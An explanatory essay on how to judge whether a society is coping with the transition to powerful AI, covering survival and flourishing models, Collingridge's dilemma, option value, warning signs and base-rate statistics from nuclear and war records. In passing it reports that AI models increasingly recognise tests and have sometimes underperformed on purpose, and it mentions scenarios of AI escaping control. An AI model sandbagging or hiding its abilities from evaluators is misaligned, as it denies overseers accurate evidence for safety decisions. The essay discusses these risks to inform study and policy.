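# How to tell whether a society is surviving or failing a technological transition: indicators and their limits

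## What counts as surviving or failing, and what an indicator is

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes how a society produces, governs and defends itself. Industrialisation was one, and the arrival of powerful AI would be another. Powerful AI here means AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in most cognitive work and can act on its own for long periods. A society in such a transition has good reason to ask whether it is going well while it can still act on the answer. A well-known version of this question appears in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, where a panel asks an astronomer what one thing she would ask an alien civilization. She says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

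In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied her question to AI. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He describes five kinds of danger: the newcomers might have hostile aims of their own; terrorists might use them to kill on a large scale; a dictator or a company might use them to seize power; their peaceful work might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth; and the speed of change might destabilise society in other ways. Amodei thinks the odds of getting through are good. He also writes that governments should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time before taking much stronger action. Following that advice requires knowing what such evidence would look like.

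The astronomer would have asked survivors, but people in the middle of a transition have none to ask. They must work out for themselves which outcomes count as survival and what they can observe now that would help them tell which outcome is coming.

### Six outcomes

Extinction is the clearest failure. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but without effective influence over the economy, the state or culture, and with no way to regain it. Lock-in of a bad order can happen while humans are still in charge, for example, when a dictatorship or a mistaken moral code becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment and the worse cases of lock-in.

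Collapse with recovery is harder to classify. A society loses much of its population, institutions or technology, then rebuilds over decades or centuries. People who live through the collapse would call it failure, but a historian a thousand years later might not, so any verdict needs to state the date at which the outcome is judged. The remaining outcomes are survival with a poor future and survival with a good one.

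William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, quantifies the difference between those last two in *Better Futures* (2025). He uses "Surviving" (S) for the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" (F) for the expected value of the future if society avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing to 100% without reducing the threats would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F], and it rises to 361 when Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%.

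MacAskill says that the 80% and the 10% are close to his own views, but nobody has measured either. He grants that the quality of the future is probably harder to influence than the chance of survival, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. Because he counts futures with astronomical amounts of suffering as failures of Flourishing, a world can "survive" in his sense and still be worse than an empty one.

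The low figure for Flourishing rests on an argument in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth, without war and with very little animal suffering, and argues that even this could fall far short of the best possible future. For instance, if digital minds one day outnumber people and society treats them as property, most of the possible value might be lost without anyone in power noticing. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as something like a product of many factors, so one low factor drags down the whole.

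Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by comparing gambles. If a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than getting a given future for certain, that future is worth less than half as much as the near-best one. They admit that this makes their conclusion sound strange, because it implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who would refuse that gamble has reason to estimate Flourishing much higher. If Surviving and Flourishing are both 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to 1.

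### Viatopia

A society may be able to check whether it is in a position to reach a good distant future, even though it cannot check today whether that future will be good. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not yet reached a near-best future but is on course for one, whatever that future turns out to contain. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and heads for it, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time and has no view of where society should be going.

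In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more strictly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. For moral views that reject numerical values, he instead requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

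Under the strict version, a society with an even chance of the best feasible outcome or extinction just qualifies, because its expected value is exactly half. MacAskill's illustrative figures for the present, 80% and 10%, give an expected value of 8%, far below the threshold. No instrument could measure either figure, since both are the judgements of an ideal observer.

His list of features is more usable, though he calls it provisional. It starts with things useful to a society whatever its aims, modelled on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want, and then adds conditions that help a society steer its course. Some of these features are much easier to observe than others.

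| Feature | What people can observe now | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Output, incomes, prices | Very little |
| Scientific and technological capability | Discoveries, tests of what people and machines can do | Secret work |
| Ability to coordinate and avoid war | Wars, treaties kept and broken | Whether restraint would hold under greater strain |
| Ability to reap gains from trade | Trade flows and barriers | Bargains that nobody struck |
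| Very low catastrophic risk | Accidents and narrow escapes | The probability itself |
| Options kept open | Governments that lose elections and leave, laws with expiry dates | Which futures have already closed |
| Reflection on values | Time and money that people give to it | Whether it improves their values |
| Deliberation in which better arguments win | Who gets a hearing, who changes their mind | Which arguments are better |
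| Decisions that give people what they value | Voting rules, polls set against policy | What people would value on reflection |
| Stable structures | The age of institutions, the crises they have outlasted | How they would take a shock without precedent |

The easiest rows to fill in are the ones that a rich but badly steered society would also pass. Stability has a further problem, because lock-in means an order that nobody can overturn. MacAskill recognises this, and in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours he spoke of "lock-out", which means fixing in place a process that is deliberately open-ended, as the United States Constitution does at its best. A count of years without constitutional upheaval would not distinguish lock-in from lock-out.

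The essay's list omits concentration of power, as David Mathers pointed out in a comment. MacAskill covered it in the interview, where he asked how widely a society distributes power, who holds it, and when and how the society makes its largest decisions. These are easier to observe than the quality of an argument, but people who worry about the same catastrophes disagree about whether power should be spread widely. If many different actors could each build a bioweapon or a hostile AI, a world with only a few powerful actors may be safer, a view MacAskill calls "not an insane" one. He rejects it because a single ruler would probably hold mistaken moral views, would have gained power through a process that favours ruthless people, and would seldom face the disagreement from equals that leads people to reconsider.

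### Disagreement about the good

People disagree about what a good future is and about how good the present is. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how people with different moral outlooks see different catastrophes in today's world. Many religious believers see mass unbelief, opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and environmentalists see the loss of species and ecosystems. Anyone building an index of how well humanity is doing would have to favor some of these views over others.

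MacAskill answers that people can often identify a good waystation without knowing the destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education keeps options open, and lost travellers do well to climb to higher ground. In the interview he added that groups with different values can trade. A society that arranged such trades would not have to decide which group was right. For example, someone who cares about Earth and the near future could leave distant star systems to a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, and both might get nearly everything they wanted.

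Mathers was not persuaded, and asked why people would be any better at describing viatopia if they have always been bad at describing utopia. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected to the item about better arguments because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also doubted that most people are equipped to reflect well on their values at all. The waystation reply works well for abundance, knowledge and safety from catastrophe, which are useful under almost any moral outlook. It works much less well for the conditions of good steering, because somebody has to judge whether the steering is good. Trade helps when people want different things, but it helps much less when one group abhors what another would do with its share.

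When the interviewer suggested that the idea might be trivially true, MacAskill conceded that it was a framework for organising thought and not very substantive in itself. But he maintained that it changes priorities. A protopian might race towards powerful AI to find cures, while someone aiming at viatopia would accept a delay to avoid locking in a bad future.

People agree more on what counts as failure than on what counts as success, so measures of failure start with broader support. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking remarked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people agree far more about what they do not want, such as illness and poverty, than about what they do. This is one person's impression, but it fits the outcomes above. Almost every moral outlook counts extinction as a loss, while people with different values draw the line between a poor future and a good one in different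 places.

### Harm, response and capacity

A city can assess how well it copes with fire in three ways. It can measure the harm done by counting the buildings that burned last year. It can measure the quality of the response by checking how soon the alarm came, how long the engines took and whether the same warehouse burned twice. It can measure its capacity to respond by inspecting the engines, hydrants and training records. A city may do well on one measure and badly on another, as when a town with no fire brigade has few fires because the summer was wet.

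The same division applies to AI. Harm includes the deaths, thefts and outages that AI systems cause. The response includes how quickly a developer notices that a system has misbehaved, whether it tells anyone, and whether the repair lasts. Capacity includes inspectors with legal powers, trained staff, rehearsed plans and the means to switch a system off. Some of this capacity is for coping with an emergency at once, and some is for adapting over years. Harm is the clearest of the three to observe, but a low count may reflect skill, luck or poor reporting. A response can be judged only after something has gone wrong. Capacity can be inspected at any time, but nobody knows whether it works until someone tries to use it.

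### Indicators and how much they tell

An indicator is something people can observe now and use as evidence about a state or outcome they cannot observe directly. A leading indicator changes before the outcome does, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Building permits lead construction because builders apply for them before they build. Unemployment is a lagging indicator of recession because it often keeps rising after the recession ends. Capacity measures are usually meant to lead. Counts of harm lag behind the events they record, although a small harm may give early warning of a large one of the same kind. A lagging indicator is of little practical use for an irreversible failure, however accurate it is.

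Validity is the degree to which an indicator tracks what it is meant to track. Reported accidents may rise because there are more accidents or because reporting has improved. National income is a valid measure of how much an economy produces but a poor measure of whether people still control it, since output could also boom if people were permanently disempowered. An indicator's validity therefore depends on the outcome it is used to measure, so people need to define "failing" before they can say whether a reading is evidence of it.

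The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of a reading if society is failing, divided by the probability of the same reading if society is surviving. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that society is failing, and then an alarm goes off that would appear in 60% of failing societies and 30% of surviving ones. The likelihood ratio is 2. Among 1,000 societies with a 20% failure rate, the alarm would appear in 120 of the 200 failing ones and 240 of the 800 surviving ones. Since 120 of the 360 alarms would be in failing societies, the observer's estimate should rise from 20% to 33%.

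The alarm is twice as likely in a failing society, but an observer who hears it should still think survival twice as likely as failure. Without an alarm, the estimate would fall to 12.5%, because 80 of the 640 societies without one are failing. A second alarm of equal strength would raise the estimate from 33% to 50% if it were independent of the first, and five independent alarms would raise it to about 89%. Five newspaper reports of the same accident count as one alarm, so they would leave the estimate at 33%.

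If the alarm were equally common in failing and surviving societies, the ratio would be 1, and hearing it should not change anyone's mind. Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to turn up evidence of its absence.

The figures of 60% and 30% are invented for the example, and real ones are hard to get. Amodei imagines Sagan's story playing out on thousands of worlds, and anyone who could visit them could count how often each alarm came before a disaster. With only one world, we have to estimate those percentages from theory, from earlier transitions that only partly resemble this one, and from judgement. Two careful people may reasonably put the ratio for the same alarm at 1.2 and at 5. Starting from the same 20%, the first would end at 23% and the second at 56%.

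## Why proof of failure may come too late

People who disagree about whether a warning is justified can often settle the question by waiting for more evidence. During a technological transition, though, people keep building their lives and businesses around the new technology in the meantime, so by the time the evidence convinces everyone, it may be too late to act on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

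David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). When only a few people owned cars, a city could have laid out its streets for trams at little extra cost, but nobody could foresee the suburbs and the traffic. By the time the traffic came, the suburbs had already been built.

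Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. According to a law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become clear only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and make it part of social and economic life. Those same steps make the technology hard to change.

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge took error to be unavoidable. He asked which decisions are easiest to recover from when they prove wrong, rather than how to improve forecasts. Genus and Stirling set out several of his criteria. A decision is corrigible if its errors are easy to correct. Its "control cost" is the cost of correcting it if it proves mistaken. When nobody knows that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. A decision is flexible if it keeps other technical options available,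 so that society does not depend on any one of them. A decision is insensitive to error if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and the mistake costs little more than the right choice would have.

He also listed signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large scale can make such projects cheap to run if they succeed, but it also makes failures slow and expensive to correct.

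Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast seems to have been right, even though building the power stations partly caused the demand. Heavy use of AI could be a misleading indicator in the same way, because companies that have paid for data centres have a strong incentive to find uses for them.

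AI does well on some of these criteria and badly on others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, anyone can keep a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, notes that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. It adds that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and repairing the fault disrupts everyone who depends on the model.

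Collingridge's criteria are useful because people can apply them before they know how a technology will turn out. Later writers have proposed ways to measure reversibility directly. But Genus and Stirling point out that his preference for small steps only suits problems that allow time for them. Climate change seems to need a larger and faster response, and a sudden advance in AI might too. Collingridge also gave no method for deciding who counts as affected by a technology, or for giving those people a say against powerful interests.

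### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution when better information is coming. A landowner who builds on a wild valley cannot restore it later, but one who waits a year can still build after learning more about what the valley is worth. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, called option value, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

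Suppose a government must decide whether to allow deployment of a new AI system. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is safe, in which case deployment brings a benefit of 10, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe, in which case deployment causes a harm of 100. The expected value of deploying now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If the government first waits for a perfect test, the delay reduces the benefit of a safe system to 9, but the government never deploys an unsafe one. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, nearly twice as much.

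Real tests miss things. If the test catches only a share *d* of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 8.55 − 5(1 − *d*), which exceeds 4.5 only when *d* is above 19%. More generally, waiting beats deploying now when

*d* > (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pL*)

where *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, *c* is the cost of delay if it is safe, and *L* is the loss if it is unsafe. Someone who puts *p* at 1% needs a test that catches 99% of unsafe systems before waiting is worthwhile. At 20% the figure falls to 4%, although at that level of danger the government would do better never to deploy at all unless the test caught more than 64%. Two officials can therefore agree completely about how good a test is and still disagree about whether to wait for it.

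A test that wrongly and permanently rejects 10% of safe systems must catch about 36% of unsafe ones to justify waiting, compared with 19% if there are no false alarms. If the test catches nothing, waiting is worth 3.55, which is less than deploying at once, so delay makes sense only if people learn something from it.

The result depends on irreversibility. If the government could withdraw an unsafe system after a loss of 10, deploying now and watching the system would be worth 9, more than waiting even for a perfect test. Waiting for a perfect test would be better only if the loss exceeded 19.

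Nobody knows *d* for the most advanced AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability when tested. A test that catches half of today's unsafe systems might catch far fewer of a later generation that can recognise the test.

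Collingridge would have objected to the 5% as well, because he thought that expressing ignorance as a probability hides how little people know. The example still shows which quantities matter and the direction of each one's effect, but a government cannot use it to decide what to do.

Option value does not always favour delay, either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some solutions are available only early. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have little reason to sign, so postponing the agreement would be irreversible.

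### The evidence dilemma

Collingridge expected knowledge of a technology's effects to arrive eventually, but with AI that knowledge may be out of date by the time it arrives. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do nothing or cause harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass.

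Rules based on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, illustrate the risk of acting early. Some governments set training-compute thresholds to decide which models need closer supervision. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, which these thresholds do not count. Training compute became a less valid indicator while the rules that relied on it were still new.

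Waiting has drawbacks too, because companies hold much of the evidence. Developers know how their models did on internal tests, and they have systems more capable than any they have released. Some harms also do not show up in tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on standard benchmarks.

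One way to ease the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger a response. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes schemes of this kind, and others that shift the burden of proof by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. But these safeguards were fairly cheap, and the companies could easily remove them. The same reasoning would meet far more resistance if the response were to stop development.

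Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms but acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. The company therefore works on some risks now and defers others until it knows more about the capabilities behind them. It expects to have warning of the deferred risks, provided that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI development. If safety research falls behind, those risks may arrive before it can address them.

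Governments can also wait for different signals in different policy areas. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), security policy should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, while policy on jobs and education can respond to measured changes in employment, wages and productivity. This division makes sense because a government can compensate people after they lose their jobs, even if it does so late and badly, but it cannot retrieve the instructions for a pathogen once they have spread.

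### Why no alarm may sound

Evidence that would convince one careful person may fail to move a group. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students answered questionnaires as smoke filled the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

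Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting their time. A fire alarm solves that problem because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, so they can all leave without embarrassment. It works even though it is poor evidence of a fire, much weaker than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a fire.

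He argued that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work, would have this effect. Even those closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it, and people further from the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

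Milestones do not settle the matter either, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could reasonably conclude that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. A sceptic can say much the same about almost any later success. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, pointed out that people who refuse to act on disputed signs will act, at best, when it is too late to help much.

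Wright and Fermi are selected cases, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. One of his readers raised the more practical objection that people obey fire alarms partly because their schools drilled them to, so perhaps a society could pick a fairly arbitrary advance in AI and practise responding to it.

AI companies have tried something similar with their published safety frameworks, which commit them to particular measures if a model reaches a given capability. In 2025, several reported that they could not tell whether new models had crossed a threshold. They acted anyway, so the frameworks worked to a degree, but there was now dispute over whether the thresholds had been crossed.

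The fear of looking foolish has probably faded since 2017. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the 2026 safety report, which discusses loss of control over AI at length. But experts still disagree. The report's contributors include both people from Forethought, which published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and the two computer scientists best known for arguing that AI will spread slowly. Yudkowsky was also writing only about when AGI would arrive. People could agree that it had arrived and still disagree about whether society was failing to cope with it.

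### Sudden and gradual failure

The signs to expect depend on how a society fails, and ordinary statistics would look very different in a sudden failure than in a gradual one. A sudden failure might be an engineered pandemic, a coup that relies on AI, or a system that escapes control and acts before anyone can stop it. In a gradual failure, people might hand over one decision after another, with no single step seeming worth resisting, until they could no longer take back control.

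| Indicator | Before a sudden failure | During a gradual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Likely to move first, unless systems hide their abilities | Move early, but do not show who is in charge |
| Near misses, which stop short of serious harm | May appear, though the first attempt could succeed | Few, because nothing breaks |
| Deaths and damage | Flat until the event | Flat, or falling as machines make fewer mistakes |
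| Output and average income | Flat or rising | Rising |
| Employment and wages | May not move at all | Could move early, if people lose bargaining power |
| Human power to overrule AI decisions | May hold until the event | Shrinks slowly, with no obvious danger line |

Output and income would give no warning in either case. Counts of harm would give little more, and a long run of quiet years is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. Capability tests are the best hope of warning before a sudden failure, but they may not catch systems that recognise a test.

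The early signs of gradual failure are visible but hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but they did find signs of weaker demand for young workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. They also cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept the tools' output without checking it. These findings would probably appear in a society on its way to disempowerment, but also in one adjusting to a useful tool, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 for now. The ratio would be higher for evidence that people had tried and failed to take decisions back from AI.

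Whether a change is sudden or gradual also depends on how fast institutions work. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the real decision had been forced within 24 hours, it would probably have been different and far riskier.

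If events sped up, decisions would not speed up as much, because people would still need to sleep and argue, and committees would still meet on their usual schedules. American regulators met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19 almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been part of the reason. If events moved ten times as fast, that gap would contain about ten months' worth of events at today's pace.

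MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause an acceleration on roughly this scale. They list decisions that would come in quick succession and be hard to reverse, such as who controls the most capable systems, what to do about new weapons of mass destruction, which rights digital minds have and who may claim resources in space. At the present pace of change, ten years would be a normal time for a legal system to settle the status of digital minds. At ten times that pace, an industry that treats them as property could grow up long before a court ruled, and its owners would then fight to keep what they had.

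### The case that there will be time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that this picture is wrong about the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan predicted that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and that work will change a great deal yet stay mostly the same. On catastrophic risk, he wrote that "we have work to do but we're on track". He argued that policymakers should make society more resilient and help useful applications spread.

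On speed, they separate what AI can do from its effect on the economy. Before a new capability affects the economy, companies must build products, reorganise how people work and satisfy regulators. More computer chips do little to speed up these steps, and each step gives people a chance to notice problems. If they are right, people will see and respond to smaller harms before AI spreads far enough to do irreversible damage. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, but society would have a long middle period to correct its mistakes.

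Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that early action would help. According to a review of their work in the law journal Jotwell, they think laws written now to prevent AGI catastrophes would aim at the wrong targets. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it was worth thinking about what an industrial world might look like, but only up to a point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that institutions will have to react to effects nobody can foresee, and they reject "the false comfort of prediction". On this view, looking for early signs of failure is less useful than being able to respond to whatever happens.

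Slow diffusion does not protect against everything. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the same Knight First Amendment Institute series, explains that the argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the argument about misuse rests on resilience. A terrorist does not need to wait for companies to reorganise. The essay argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It adds that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take more drastic and less effective measures. It therefore calls for preparing against misuse in advance.

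Critics have questioned whether slow change is necessarily normal. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. This matters most for gradual failure. Decades of slow diffusion would give people time to notice that they were losing control, but that time would help only if they were measuring the loss and could still reverse it.

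Adoption figures support both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But a hospital needs much longer to reorganise its wards than a person needs to start using a chatbot. AI has so far had no effect on overall employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would also expect a fairly calm economy at this stage. In their account, acceleration begins when AI does about as much research as people do, which requires only that a few companies use AI heavily in their own laboratories. Both views predict a fairly calm economy until then, so calm is not evidence for one over the other. The views would differ afterwards, on whether new technologies outside computing began to arrive several times faster or were still delayed by slow experiments and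 approvals. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, this proof would come very late, because they estimate that AI research effort would by then be growing at least 25-fold a year.

Observers could begin a different comparison now, using the adaptation buffer, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For each dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, they could measure the buffer and compare it with the time society takes to put a working defence in place. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, defences should usually be ready before the buffer runs out, even as AI improves. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the buffer should shrink from one capability to the next while response times stay about the same, until attackers regularly have the capability before defences are ready.

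## What years without a catastrophe show

People often argue that a society is coping with a dangerous technology because nothing terrible has happened yet. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and AI chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe. Both facts are evidence of safety, and we can use simple probability to estimate roughly how strong that evidence is.

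### The highest risk that fits a clean record

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that they would not reject is

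*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 81 years without nuclear war, the highest annual risk that fits the record is about 3.6%. At that level of risk, the chance of getting through the next century without a nuclear war would be only 2.5%. Starting the count in 1949, when the first Soviet bomb test ended the US monopoly, raises the highest annual risk to 3.8%. For four years of AI chatbots without a catastrophe, it is about 53%.

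These figures are ceilings, and much lower risks fit the same records better. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, but the chance of nuclear war in the next century is 63% at 1% a year and about 10% at 0.1%. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

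The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons and even more doubtful for AI. If the risk changes, a clean record limits only the total risk over the whole period. Any estimate of next year's risk then depends on an assumed trend, and the record can't show which trend is right. If the rate of AI catastrophes doubles every year, four clean years are compatible with a risk of up to 96% in the fifth. If the rate halves every year, the upper limit is about 10%.

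Some of those years may not count, because a year in which no AI system could have caused a catastrophe is not evidence that systems that can are safe. If only the last of the four years had such systems, the ceiling is 95%.

### The peace since 1945

Wars between states are a better test of what a quiet period shows, because there have been enough of them to study statistically. There have been few large ones since 1945, a period historians call the "long peace". In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the long peace reflects a real change or could be chance. He used the Correlates of War, a standard dataset that records battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His analysis leaves out civil wars and civilian deaths.

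*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of interstate wars by battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To see whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. He kept the starting date of every war but drew each war's size at random from the full list of 95. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. A period as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less, appeared in about 11%.

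Long quiet periods are common in the simulations because a few wars are far larger than the rest. The smallest wars in the data had 1,000 battle deaths, and the Second World War had 16.6 million. The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. In such a series, many small wars occur in a row before one that is far larger than all of them.

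Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003 to find when the real world would have had fewer large wars than 95% of them. He assumed that real large wars would continue at the slower post-war rate. Reaching that point took about 100 more years, and in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, a 2018 interview in Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140. Even if no large wars had occurred after 2003, the date would have come only a few decades sooner, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the possibility of a period without large wars.

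Clauset's result does not prove that the risk of war is unchanged. With so few large wars, his test could easily miss a moderate improvement, and he says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Other researchers have found signs of a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of war sizes rather than focusing on the largest and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also found a change around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994.

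The answer depends partly on the unit. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, repeated Clauset's test with battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, the right unit for a random person's risk of dying in war. A shift after 1950 appears in that unit but not in absolute numbers. Clauset objects that world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence seem to decline. He adds that dividing this way amounts to assuming a larger Canadian population would make a war in Yemen more violent. For a society worried about its own survival, the absolute size of the largest wars matters more, because the average person's risk could fall while the chance of a war that destroys civilisation stayed the same.

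Clauset estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years, if the process that produces wars has not changed. On the same assumption, he calculates a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. He does not treat this as a forecast, and he takes the absence of such a war from earlier history as a sign that the rules of conflict were once different. They must have been, since the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, which made such a war impossible for most of that history.

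Clauset concludes that efforts to prevent large wars have not yet changed the numbers enough to show whether they are working, but he accepts separate evidence that democracy, alliances and trade make war less likely. Evidence about why a disaster has become less likely can be available much sooner than a statistical trend. This matters for AI because there is no comparable record of large AI disasters, and society can't wait a century for one to accumulate.

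### Near misses

Years without a catastrophe may still include near misses. In November 1979, a training program simulating a large Soviet missile attack ended up on live American warning computers. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Both incidents can be read as evidence that the safeguards worked or that the world was lucky.

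Counting near misses does not settle the argument. The yearly risk of war by false alarm is the number of serious alarms per year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war. Suppose there have been five such alarms in 81 years. Since none led to war, the 5% standard allows a chance of up to 45% per alarm, or a yearly risk of up to 2.8%. With twenty alarms, the chance per alarm could be no more than 14%, but alarms would be four times as common, so the yearly risk could be up to 3.4%. Both limits are close to the 3.6% that comes from counting the years alone.

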